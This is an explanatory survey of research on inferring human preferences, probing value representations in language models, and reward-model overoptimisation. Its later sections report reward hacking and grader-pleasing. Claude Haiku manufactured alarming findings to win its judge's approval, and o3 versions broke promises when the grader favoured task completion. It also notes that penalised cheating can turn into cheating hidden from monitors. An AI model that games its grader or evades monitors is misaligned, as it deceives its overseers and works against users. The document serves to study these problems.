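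This should have been easier than learning a latent preference, since the request indicated what the user wanted. The low scores suggest that reward models apply a general standard of what makes a good answer even when a request calls for something else. However, no real users took part. Language models wrote the requests, and some may have pointed less clearly to one answer than they were meant to.

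### Learning from a few of a person's choices

Most people don't describe their tastes in every request, so a system would have to infer them from a few earlier choices. Sun, Xu and Wei (*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, 2026) trained a network that takes some of a new person's choices as part of its input and predicts the next one without retraining.

They found that it helps to include how long the person took to decide. In a common psychological model, someone comparing two options gathers evidence until it clearly favours one of them. The bigger the difference in value, the faster this happens. The average choice and the average time then reveal the difference:

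$$r_A - r_B = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average time}}$$

Choosing A counts as +1 and choosing B as −1. The model makes these predictions, with time in arbitrary units:

| Difference in value | Chance of choosing the better option | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.19 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.12 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 0.06 |

The person nearly always picks the better option whether the difference is 4 or 8, so an observer would need to see a great many choices to distinguish the two from choices alone. But the person takes half as long to choose, on average, when the difference is 8.

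Sun and colleagues argue that choices alone can never be enough for a network to adapt to every new person, but their proof covers only a very simple network. If people choose as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, enough varied choices would reveal the differences in their preferences, so the obstacle is the network rather than the data. Response times share a limit with Bradley–Terry scores, because a choice can be easy without mattering to the person.

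In a simulation with new people whose preferences differed from those in the training data, response times raised a small network's accuracy from 69% to 88%. The gain was smaller with real data from 42 people who chose between pairs of snacks. After seeing 16 choices, the network predicted new people's choices 63% of the time without response times and 71% of the time with them. It also received each person's own ratings of the snacks, so it only had to learn how people combined their ratings when they would get one of two snacks at random.

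People's reasons may be more useful than their response times. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, He, Qi and colleagues (2026) had 32 trained annotators choose the better chatbot answer in each pair, or mark the two as equally good. The annotators then watched a replay of their own session and explained their decisions. A language model received up to eight of one annotator's earlier judgements and predicted that annotator's judgement of a new pair.

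The recommended version used eight judgements with reasons. It correctly predicted 58.1% of judgements about harmlessness, 9.9 percentage points more than the same language model without personal data. For helpfulness, it correctly predicted 55.8%, a gain of 5.8 points. Across all versions, adding reasons to the judgements improved the predictions, while adding a log of the annotator's clicks and reading times made them worse. Predictions were also more accurate when the examples came from the annotator being predicted than from somebody else, by about three points for harmlessness and four for helpfulness.

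But the system didn't do significantly better than always predicting each annotator's most frequent verdict. If an annotator often says that two answers are equally good, predicting a tie every time works about as well as studying their reasons. Knowing the individual should help most when an annotator disagrees with the majority, but in those cases the system was right only about 36% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three verdicts. However, the language models were fairly old and the annotators never judged the same pair twice, so it's unclear how much better any system could have done.

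### New people, new items and new situations

These studies differ in what they counted as new:

| Study | Whose preferences | What was new in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues | 1,784 people | Many kinds of question absent from the twins' data |
| Park and colleagues | 1,052 people | Survey questions, some close to the interview, and games for money |
| Toubia and colleagues | 2,058 people | Kinds of question that were new to the twins' data, but mostly well known |
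| Zhou and Li | Invented users | Requests for different styles |
| Sun and colleagues | 42 people | People, with the same kind of snack choice |
| He and colleagues | 32 people | Pairs of answers, with the same people and tasks |

Only the three studies of digital twins tested whether models could predict the same people's answers to new kinds of question. Personal data helped most with Park and colleagues' survey questions, many of which related to what people had told the interviewer. It helped much less in the mega-study, and not at all in the games. The studies used different models and measures, so this pattern is only suggestive, but we would expect it if models are better at finding a person's views in their data than at extending those views to new situations.

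Like a reward model, a twin gives an answer even when its data contain little that is relevant to the question. In the mega-study, the twins' answers were closer to those of a model with no personal data (an average distance of 0.175 on a scale from 0 to 1) than to those of the people they represented (0.252). If the widow deciding whether to move in with her daughter has never said anything about living with family, her twin's advice may therefore reflect the language model more than her own preferences.

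## Do models learn human values without being trained on preferences?

A twin that falls back on its language model could still give the widow good advice if the model has already learned a lot about what people want. Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, and what people write depends on what they want. Other systems that work around people also do better if they can anticipate what people will do. Some researchers therefore expect such systems to represent human preferences without being trained on them. A developer would then need only a few labelled examples to find that representation, which might cover far more situations than the labels do.

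### Apples and an electric fence

*RL agents Implicitly Learning Human Preferences* (Wichers, 2020) tested this idea in a simple game. An agent earns reward by pressing a button to collect apples. If it takes too many, a simulated human gets angry and starts taking the apples away. The agent can press another button to switch on an electric fence that scares the human off, but it loses reward for every step the fence stays on. The best strategy is to switch the fence on just before the human gets angry, so the agent has to keep track of the human's mood, although it isn't rewarded for doing so.

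Wichers then used only 50 labelled examples to train small networks, called classifiers, to tell whether the human was content. Some received the agent's activations, the numbers its network computes internally, and others received the picture of the game. A classifier's score is the chance that it rates a random contented state above a random discontented one, so guessing scores 0.5.

| What the classifier received | Score |
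|---|---|
| Activations of the agent | 0.93 |
| Picture of the game | 0.80 |
| Activations of an agent that lost nothing when the human took apples | 0.79 |
| Activations of a network trained only to compress and redraw the picture | 0.60 |

The agent in the third row played almost the same game but didn't need to track the human's mood, and its activations were no more useful than the picture. So the first row's advantage came from what its agent had to learn, not just from having a trained network.

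The "human" in this game was a few lines of code whose only preference was about the number of apples. The agent also used what it had learned when it drove the "human" off with an electric fence, so an agent can represent someone's preferences without serving them.

A team of four that included the same researcher later tried the idea in the video game Doom. The classifier had to detect whether a monster, which stood in for the human, was attacking the agent or another character. With 50 examples, using the agent's network worked no better than using the screen, and the team dropped the project. A reader of the results suggested testing preferences of intermediate difficulty, because the agent's network wouldn't help with a preference that is obvious from the screen, and the agent won't have learned one as subtle as how sublime someone finds a haiku. The team agreed but didn't run that test.

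A more recent experiment better shows when agents learn about others. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (Mon-Williams, Taylor-Davies et al., 2025) trained agents to make soup with partners who were fast at some jobs and slow at others. The agents could tell their partner which job to do, and apart from some early hints, they were rewarded only for delivering soup. They learned to work well with partners they had never met. The researchers could also read a partner's speed from an agent's memory using a linear probe, a weighted sum of a network's activations fitted to labelled examples. When agents couldn't assign jobs, their memory contained much less information about their partners, even less than that of an agent trained with only one partner.

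Speed is an ability rather than a preference, but the result suggests that a system learns about people only as far as doing so improves its own performance. Knowing why the human wanted apples would not have helped the agent in the apple game, but the agent would need to know this to predict whether the human would also want pears.

### Preferences inside language models

Predicting text should teach a system about a much wider range of preferences, because people write about nearly everything they care about. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) looked for signs of this in three families of language models. They trained linear probes on a few hundred pairs of answers to tell the chosen answer from the rejected one.

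On a widely used set of human comparisons from Anthropic, the probes were right about 60% of the time. They worked about as well on models that had only been pretrained as on models with further training, so pretraining alone had produced the signal. Asking the models directly which answer was better was less useful, and even a model with 14 billion parameters did no better than guessing on these comparisons.

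Galatolo and Beloucif argue that 60% accuracy is close to the limit, because the human annotators agreed with each other only about 63% of the time. But the limit could be higher. Suppose each annotator independently picks the more popular answer 75.5% of the time. Two annotators then agree in 0.755² + 0.245² = 63% of cases, but a probe that always picked the more popular answer would be right 75.5% of the time. The probes found a real signal, but they may have missed part of it.

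Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, got similar results with the same human comparisons and a different model. A linear probe picked the preferred answer 61.5% of the time and a small nonlinear network 64.9%, while always picking the longer answer scored 51.8%. Kirin trained on 32,000 labelled pairs, 64 times as many as Galatolo and Beloucif usually used, but the linear probe was hardly more accurate than theirs. This fits the idea that a little data is enough to locate what a model already represents. It also suggests that more labels won't help much if the representation is a poor guide to human preferences.

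An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported 95% accuracy. In that test the preferred answer always came first, and the classifier had mostly learned to favour the first answer. When Kirin reversed the order, the classifier's accuracy fell to 19%. Other striking claims about what models represent deserve the same check.

Later training may also hide preferences that a model picked up in pretraining. Galatolo and Beloucif examined answers that people from many countries and age groups had chosen or rejected in comparisons. A pretrained Llama model's average activations differed clearly between chosen and rejected answers. This difference was much smaller or absent in the version that developers had trained further to be a good assistant. Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that models with this further training are poor judges of what people outside the mainstream want.

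### Moral concepts without moral training

Similar evidence suggests that models learn moral concepts in pretraining. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that activations in all seven of the pretrained-only models it examined distinguished five kinds of moral concern, such as care, fairness and loyalty, although some of the differences were small. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found that models represent such concerns as related but distinct, and that this structure appears early in pretraining. When two concerns conflicted in a dilemma, the activations partly combined them, but most of what they represented was specific to the conflict. Reblitz-Richardson concludes that the model represents the tension itself, not a verdict it has already reached. If so, something else has to determine how much each concern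 counts, as with love and freedom in the reward models built from Gemma and Llama.

*Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026) extracts verdicts from a model without any human labels, by searching for a set of verdicts that are consistent with each other according to the model's own predictions. Models trained on these verdicts matched or beat models trained on human labels. This is the best evidence here that pretraining teaches models a good deal about what people consider right and wrong. However, people had already judged all the test cases. Consistency is also a weak requirement in unfamiliar cases, where several incompatible sets of verdicts might each meet it.

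*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a mathematical proof that any model trained to predict text already contains a reward function, which a developer can calculate from the model's predictions. The proof assumes that the text comes from near-optimal experts. This is a strong assumption, and a normative one of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann describe. Under it, a scam email counts as expert work just as a letter of condolence does, so the resulting reward function needn't match what people value.

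### Wentworth's argument

In *Alignment By Default*, Wentworth (2020) asks whether representations like these could lead to an AI that pursues human values without any special effort. He begins with a model that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It would predict everything they do, so in a sense it would contain their values, but nobody could locate them in the model. Predictive power alone therefore isn't enough to pick out human values.

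A simulation of every molecule in a forest likewise has no part that stands for "tree". But real networks trained for prediction often have a single artificial neuron, or a direction in their activations, that responds to trees. Wentworth argues that this is because no real network can track every molecule, so it needs summaries. The fact that something is a tree can affect things far away, but the exact positions of its molecules don't. He uses the term "natural abstraction" for a summary of everything that matters at a distance.

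Wentworth thinks that "human" is a natural abstraction and that values are part of it, much as branching patterns are part of our concept of a tree. He sees about a 70% chance that networks trained for prediction represent human values in some simple form.

A developer would then train the system on data about what people want. These data always capture people's values imperfectly, and a system with no prior knowledge may learn the imperfections too. But a system that already represents human values could score well by using that representation, and it would then pursue people's real values even though its training data only approximated them.

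Getting a network to use a concept of human values it has already learned requires data within a narrow range of quality. The data must be good enough to show that human values are the right concept to use, but too noisy for the network to do better by modelling how people produced the labels. Suppose a network represents both what is good for users and what annotators approve of. These concepts favour different answers in one comparison out of 50, and in those cases annotators pick the answer they approve of 80% of the time. A set of 50 comparisons contains about one such case, which could easily be noise. A set of 50,000 contains about 1,000, and in about 800 of them the annotators' choice goes against what is good for users, so training will favour the concept of what annotators approve of.

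Wentworth says this range of quality may not exist. He gives a 70% chance that networks represent human values simply and, if they do, a 10–20% chance that training will latch onto those values. Multiplying these gives 7–14%, and his overall estimate is about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

The main objection is that a network that predicts people well will also represent what people *say* about their values, and probably what each of many different groups would say. Labels are also something people say, so one of these representations will probably fit the labels better than the network's representation of the values themselves. Wentworth agrees, and this is largely why his estimate is so low.

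The probing studies give some support to the early part of his argument, since models do seem to represent moral concepts and preferences in fairly simple ways. They can't test the later part, because they score a probe by how often it agrees with annotators. A probe that detected what annotators approve of would score at least as high as one that detected what people value. To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases in which annotators later regretted their choices.

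### Knowing human values and holding them

By 2023, GPT-4 could answer many ethical questions sensibly, which started a dispute about what its answers showed. Members of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which had long argued that making advanced AI safe would be very hard, took one side. One of its founders, Eliezer Yudkowsky, had illustrated the difficulty with a story about a person who wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building. A machine could grant the wish by throwing her out, because the person didn't specify that she should be alive and unhurt.

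Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argues that GPT-4 should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic. He distinguishes three things a developer might want:

- a machine that understands human values;
- a function that people can consult to find out how good any outcome is;
- a machine that cares about what this function says.

Barnett accepts that MIRI always expected advanced AI to understand people. But he argues that its researchers also expected it to be hard to produce a function that judges outcomes by human values. He thinks GPT-4 comes close to providing one, because people can ask it whether an outcome is good and get an answer nearly as reliable as an average person's. He doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values.

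Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligent machine to have trouble predicting human judgements. He thinks the complexity of human values matters because all that detail has to be in the machine's goals, not just in its model of the world. Barnett answered that he hadn't made the claim Yudkowsky was rebutting. Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, had argued years earlier that a machine could understand what its designers meant and still maximise the flawed function they had given it. Barnett quotes Bensinger as conceding that he and Yudkowsky hadn't expected AI to handle language so well so early, and that this changed some of their views.

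Another critic compared Barnett's function to dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. That is also a simple way to consult human judgement, and nobody thinks it would make a powerful AI system safe. Others replied that a language model can be part of the system and advise on every step, whereas a stranger on the phone would be too slow and wouldn't know the context.

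Part of the disagreement is about what "human values" means. Barnett means the judgements ordinary people make, while some of his critics mean the judgements people would reach if they knew more and thought for much longer. GPT-4's sensible answers are good evidence that a model can reproduce ordinary judgements, and Barnett seems right that this turned out to be easier than it once looked. Those answers are much weaker evidence about what people would conclude on reflection.

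They also don't establish how well such a function works in new situations. Barnett's function has to score any outcome, but being as reliable as an average person doesn't help much when people have no settled judgment, as with the semi-sentient teddy bears. It is also unclear whether the function's scores would stay reliable if a system searched for outcomes that score highly.

Models' moral judgements may not get closer to people's as the models become more capable. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) gave models 116 short moral stories that a representative sample of Americans had already judged. Most models put more weight on care and fairness than the Americans did, and less on authority, loyalty and sanctity. For each developer, the larger and more capable models were further from the human answers. The study collected the models' own judgements, not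 their predictions of what Americans would say, so it doesn't show that larger models know less about what Americans think. But a developer who uses a model's judgements as a guide to human values can't assume that a more capable model will be more accurate.

### Do models act on the values they state?

If a model can predict what people value without being guided by those values, its answers to ethical questions are not enough to show how it will act. Researchers have tested whether models' choices match the values expressed in their answers. These tests measure the models' own preferences, meaning consistent tendencies to choose one thing over another, rather than how well the models predict what people value.

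*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared how 24 language models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, with the choices they made in 3,000 written dilemmas. The results depended heavily on which answers the models could give. When one large Llama model had to pick a side every time, the correlation between its stated ranking and its choices was about 0.2. When it could also answer "equal" or "depends" to the questions about its values, the correlation rose to about 0.7, because only its firmer preferences counted towards the ranking. When models could give these answers in the dilemmas as well, many did so most of the time, and the correlation for many models fell to around zero or below.

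There is therefore no single figure for how closely models' choices match their stated values. The match depends partly on how the models are asked, as it did with Lichtenstein and Slovic's gamblers. Putting a model's own ranking into its instructions didn't reliably make its choices fit that ranking, and often made the match worse.

Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, studied medical decisions, where it is possible to put a number on the trade-off. For each patient, a model estimated the probability of an illness and separately decided whether to diagnose it, rule it out or defer the decision. Leaving deferral aside, suppose missing an illness is *r* times as bad as a false alarm. The model should then diagnose the illness whenever its probability *p* is high enough:

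$$p > \frac{1}{1+r}$$

If a model reports that a missed illness is nine times as bad, it should diagnose anyone whose probability is above 10%. If it actually waits until the probability is above 25%, it is acting as if a missed illness were only three times as bad. Yamin and colleagues found this kind of exaggeration in all the models they tested. They also measured how many of a model's decisions fitted the costs it reported, and how many fitted the costs they had inferred from its decisions:

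| Model | Fitted the reported costs | Fitted the inferred costs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41% | 73% |

The inferred costs had an advantage because the team had fitted them to the same decisions. Still, a hospital that relied on the priorities reported by GPT-5 with minimal reasoning would have been wrong about three-quarters of the model's decisions.

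Telling the models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but often too little or too far, and sometimes the wrong way. Their apparent preferences also changed when the researchers added each model's own probability estimate to the question. The models deferred less often, as if deferring had become more costly.

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) object that many tests of this kind involve only imaginary choices. They cite Gu and colleagues, who asked models what they would do about a runaway trolley. The dilemmas that Mahajan and colleagues used are also imaginary. Wang and colleagues instead had 20 models choose between two tasks and then start work on the one they chose. Such a choice is closer to a revealed preference, although it is unclear whether a model gives anything up by doing a task.

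The models' choices had a lot in common:

- They were more inclined to pick the shorter version of a task if it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than if it was creative, such as inventing metaphors.
- Nearly all of them preferred abstract questions, modelled on what they wrote when free to write anything, to every category of real question from the website Quora.
- They avoided questions to which an honest answer would be unwelcome. Such a question scored 310 Elo points lower than an otherwise similar one, which means that a model would choose it only about 14% of the time.

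More capable models had stronger and more consistent preferences. On the Quora questions, for example, they were less likely to prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Wang and colleagues argue that training doesn't obviously explain many of these preferences, since developers want models to do tedious work such as alphabetising, which the models avoided. But they had no models that had only been pretrained, so they couldn't tell which stage of training the preferences came from. They also didn't give people the same choices, so we don't know how much the models' preferences differ from human ones, though most people would presumably avoid alphabetising too.

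None of this shows that models can't predict what people want. A model may correctly predict that the owner of a failing shop would want an honest opinion of her business plan, and still answer somebody else's question. Even a model that predicted human preferences perfectly might not act on them, and asking it about its values is a poor way to find out whether it does. A better test would be to have the model predict what the shopkeeper wants, let it act on her behalf, and compare its actions with its prediction.

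## Does a learned preference hold up when a system optimises for it?

A system that acts for the shopkeeper may write hundreds of business plans and give her the one that a reward model scores highest. This is a harder test of the reward model than predicting which of two plans she would prefer, because a search for high scores also finds plans that the model scores too highly.

Suppose a system writes business plans for a shopkeeper, and a reward model scores them from 0 to 10. The model scores 99% of the plans correctly, and none of those gets more than 9. The other 1% are worthless plans that include a promise to triple sales, and the model gives them 10. If the system shows the shopkeeper a plan at random, she gets a worthless one 1% of the time. If it writes 10 plans and shows her the one with the highest score, she gets a worthless one about 10% of the time. This rises to 63% with 100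 plans and almost 100% with 1,000.

The reward model doesn't change, so in every case it would be 99% accurate on a test of random plans. The search itself causes the distribution shift, because worthless plans are rare among those the system writes but common among those it chooses.

*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney and colleagues, 2023) describes learned reward functions that failed when researchers used them to train a new agent from scratch. A new agent may try things that the agent trained alongside the reward function never did, or had stopped doing. Developers can miss this problem if they test the reward function only on the original agent.

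### The overoptimisation curve

Overoptimisation means pushing a learned score so high that the outcome people want gets worse. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements would have cost too much, so they used a large reward model instead and treated its scores as the truth. They used it to label the better answer in each pair, trained smaller reward models on those labels, and optimised answers to score well on the smaller models. They then checked the results with the large model.

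One way to optimise is to generate *n* answers and keep the one with the highest learned score. With this method, the true reward followed a simple formula:

$$R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$$

Here *d* measures how far the system has moved from the starting model. It is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. Picking the best of *n* answers gives a KL divergence of ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.2 for 10 answers and 2.4 for 1,000. The number α sets how fast the true reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly its curve bends back down.

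Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.1, and the learned score rises by 1 for each unit of *d*:

| Distance *d* | Learned score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 8 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 |

The true reward peaks at *d* = 5. By *d* = 10 the answers are no better than the starting model's, although the learned score is higher than ever. These numbers are only an illustration, since reaching *d* = 5 would mean picking the best of about 200 billion answers. Gao and colleagues tested up to 60,000 answers, or *d* = 3.2. They had chosen the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it also predicted the results between 1,000 and 60,000 well.

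Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, *d*(α − β log *d*), but the system had to move much further from its starting point for the same effect. The distance moved therefore doesn't show which of two methods has optimised harder.

Random errors in the scores can't explain why the true reward falls. Suppose the errors vary as much as the answers' true quality, and both follow a bell curve. An answer that scores 4 points above average will typically be only 2 points better than average, but one that scores 3 will typically be only 1.5 points better, so the higher-scoring answer is still likely to be better. Gao and colleagues think the true reward falls mainly because optimisation produces answers unlike the training data, such as very long ones.

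Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the true reward held up better. More comparisons helped too, although with fewer than about 2,000 the reward models did little better than chance. But the experiment defined the large model's scores as the true reward, so it left out errors that come from the difference between what annotators choose and what they want. With real people, a system can also exploit that difference, as the robot hand did when it only seemed to grasp the ball.

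### What newer reward models have changed

Overoptimisation also occurs in methods that train a language model directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula for overoptimisation in reinforcement learning fitted them well. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse.

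Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show how the limit depends on the amount of data. They used a reward model with 70 billion parameters in place of humans and trained newer models, with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, on its choices. They then measured the highest true reward each model could reach by picking from up to 8,192 answers to new requests.

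This peak rose very slowly with more comparisons, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of their number. If it were exactly proportional to that quantity, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the peak by only 40%, and doubling it from its level at 600 would take about 130 billion comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the average gain in true reward, in a simplified model:

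$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}$$

*M* is the number of comparisons, *K* is the KL divergence from the starting model, σ is how much the true rewards of different answers vary, and *p* is the share of all answers that would suit a particular request. Each comparison covers at most two answers, so we expect at most 2*pM* judged answers to suit that request. Once *K* is well above the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit and risks exploiting the reward model's errors.

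This has a direct consequence for new situations. With 300,000 comparisons, the limits are:

| Share of judged answers relevant to the request | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|
| All | 5.2σ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.6σ |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.0σ |

The less the comparisons have to do with a request, the less a system can gain by optimising, and the sooner it should stop.

However, the simplified model assumes that the comparisons give no information about answers they don't include. In the experiment, all the test requests were new, so the reward models must have generalised. The results are therefore better evidence for the shape of the curve than for the explanation of it. The experiment also used no human annotators. When the choices were noisy, a plain logarithm fitted about as well as the square root of a logarithm.

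Current language models can still exploit the judges used to train them. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to investigate other models for hidden bad behaviour. They first tried two ways of scoring each investigation on its own, and in both cases Haiku learned to cheat by manufacturing alarming findings or stating conclusions it hadn't established.

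Having a judge compare two investigations of the same model worked better. Haiku then matched a larger model, Claude Opus 4.6, on the team's overall measure. The team also had to include models with nothing to hide, or Haiku would have raised too many false alarms. Researchers can therefore make reward signals harder to exploit, but here they had to notice the cheating and know what a good investigation looked like.

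### Why a small average error guarantees little

Making the reward model more accurate before using it may not prevent overoptimisation. In the business plan example, the reward model is wrong by 10 points about one plan in 100, so its average error is 0.1 points. Suppose a developer improves it until it is wrong about only one plan in 1,000, which cuts the average error to 0.01. A system that can write any plan will still choose a worthless one every time. Its regret, the reward it loses compared with the best choice, is still 9 points out of 10.

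The regret has a guaranteed limit if the data cover everything the system could do. If every possible plan makes up at least a share δ of the data and the average error is ε, the error on any single plan is at most ε/δ, and the regret is at most twice that. With ten possible plans, each making up a tenth of the data, an average error of 0.01 would limit the regret to 0.2 points. But a language model can write endlessly many plans, and nearly all of them will be missing from the data.

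Developers therefore often use regularisation, which in this case means penalising the system for moving away from its starting model. This makes it costly to produce something the starting model would rarely write. The protection grows only slowly as the bad plans get rarer, though:

| How often the starting model writes a worthless plan | Distance *d* needed to write one every time | Most often it could write one at *d* = 1 |
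|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.1 | 36% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2.6 | 22% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3.7 | 10% |

If worthless plans are 10,000 times rarer, the system has to move less than twice as far to write one every time. Limiting the distance to *d* = 1 limits the damage, but also limits how much the system can improve. Gao and colleagues found that penalising distance gave the same true reward at a given distance as stopping the training early, although they warn that this finding may depend on their settings.

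Another approach is to score cautiously. Aouad and colleagues cite a 2023 proof by Zhu and colleagues about reward models that use weighted sums of features. As the data grow, the estimated rewards approach the true ones, but a system that maximises the estimates can still fail, while one that uses pessimistic estimates succeeds if the data cover the right cases. A pessimistic reward model might give a plan 0 if the data fit any score from 0 to 10. This would protect the shopkeeper from the false promise, but it would also reject a good idea that nobody had tried.

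### A different goal that fits the same reward

If two goals earn the same reward throughout training, an agent may learn to pursue either one, or a mixture of them, even if the reward is perfectly accurate.

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied this with agents in small mazes. During training, an agent earned a reward for reaching an object with a fixed shape and colour, such as a red cross. Some agents then trained on a second goal. Afterwards, Brown and Young put each agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. They used 276 pairs of objects, some with a colour or shape that had never been part of a goal.

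The agents' choices were surprisingly consistent. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often in about 90% of the other pairs. But the agents often generalised by shape more than by colour, and they still favoured features of their first goal after training on the second.

Brown and Young's method for predicting such preferences, "latent policy gradients", needs only the agent's training history. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, as many as there are shapes and colours. An object's value is the sum of the values of its shape and colour. The method simulates each stage of training by changing the hidden numbers until the goal reaches a target value. Without other objects in the maze, the change is approximately:

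$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + \frac{v^* - v}{\lVert g \rVert^2}\, g$$

Here *w* is the list of hidden numbers, *v* is the goal's current value and *v*\* is the target. The list *g* records how strongly each hidden number affects the goal's value, so features that are more prominent to the network gain more. Suppose the target is 5, and the hidden numbers for shapes have twice as strong an effect as those for colours. An agent that trains on a red cross and then on a red diamond ends up with these values:

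| Feature | After the red cross | After the red diamond |
|---|---|---|
| Cross | 4 | 4 |
| Diamond | 0 | 3.2 |
| Red | 1 | 1.8 |

The diamond's shape gains only 3.2 because red already supplies some of the value. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this agent would pick a blue cross over a blue diamond 69% of the time, even though its latest training rewarded it for reaching diamonds and never for reaching crosses.

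Brown and Young fitted the method's 57 settings to data from 298 agents. The fitted method predicted the agents' choices better than every alternative they tried, including one based only on the most recent goal. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it also made good predictions for agents with two. However, a version that left out the order of training did nearly as well, so the method may not yet capture the effect of order properly.

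This suggests developers could sometimes predict what goal an agent will pursue before putting it in a new situation. But Brown and Young knew in advance that shape and colour were the relevant features, and tested only one kind of network in one kind of maze. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that might become goals for a language model.

### Learning to please the grader

A language model might learn the goal of getting high scores from its grader, the process that evaluates its outputs. As long as the grader rewards what the developer intended, the model behaves the same as one that has learned the intended goal, so the developer can't tell from good behaviour which goal it has.

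In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to tell the two apart. They trained two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the second copy's documents these are reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task in which the model had to choose between completing the task and keeping a promise to a supervisor.

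The team used unreleased versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in training. The training was meant to improve the model's capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Broke the promise if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Both versions tended to do what the grader favoured, and the difference between the two cases grew from 16 percentage points to 78. If the models had followed only the leadership's wishes, they would have broken the promise more often in the second case than in the first.

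The team also tested harmless matters of coding style, such as which quotation marks to use. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, though the strength of the trend varied between sets. When the documents described a conflict that didn't involve the grader, the models' choices changed comparatively little. Højmark and colleagues used documents because a model may recognise a preference stated in its instructions as a test. One model sided with the users, and its stated reason was that graders would reward this.

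These results don't show that released models behave this way, since developers normally add safety training. The effect may also depend on how a developer trains a model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on versions of Olmo 3, an open model, from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but did not find the effect.

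Varied training may make a system more likely to learn to work out what the grader wants. *Physics of RL* argues this with a simplified mathematical model. If training consists of 10,000 exercises of one kind, a habit that works only for that kind has 10,000 chances to earn a reward. If the exercises are split evenly among 100 kinds, such a habit has only 100 chances, but working out what the grader wants can still earn a reward in all 10,000. A strategy that is very rare at first can therefore become dominant if the training is varied enough.

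Training on varied tasks might lead a model to replace narrow habits with a general goal, but that goal could be either helping the user or winning the grader's approval, since both can earn high scores on every kind of task. The grader's mistakes could favour the second goal, because in those cases a model that pleases the grader scores higher than one that helps the user. If so, varied training would be much less worrying with accurate graders than with graders that a model can fool.

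Measurements could help test explanations like these. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, offers a mathematical framework for describing the training pressures that make some traits more common. The framework is meant to give researchers a common way to compare arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative.

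### How far limits and fresh data help

Optimists reply that optimisation improves a system's answers up to a point, and that developers don't have to go past it. They can stop early or keep the system close to its starting model. They can also collect new comparisons as the system changes, and use them to train the reward model on the kinds of answers it now scores.

Gao and colleagues estimate how much this could help. If the system covers the same distance in *k* equal steps, with a new reward model for each, the true reward ends up β*d* log *k* higher than with a single step. With α = 1, β = 0.1 and *d* = 10, their formula for reinforcement learning gives a true reward of 7.7 in one step and 9.1 in four. They didn't test this estimate, which assumes that α and β stay the same at every step. Training each new reward model also requires someone who can judge the new answers, and people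 are least likely to be able to do that in the most unfamiliar situations.

Developers can also monitor a model for cheating, but penalising the cheating they detect may teach it to cheat in ways that the monitor can't detect. Hu, Ward and colleagues instead confined what a model learned from detected cheating to a separate set of parameters, then deleted those parameters after training (*Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, 2026). This also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. So far they have tried it only on small models with simple monitors.

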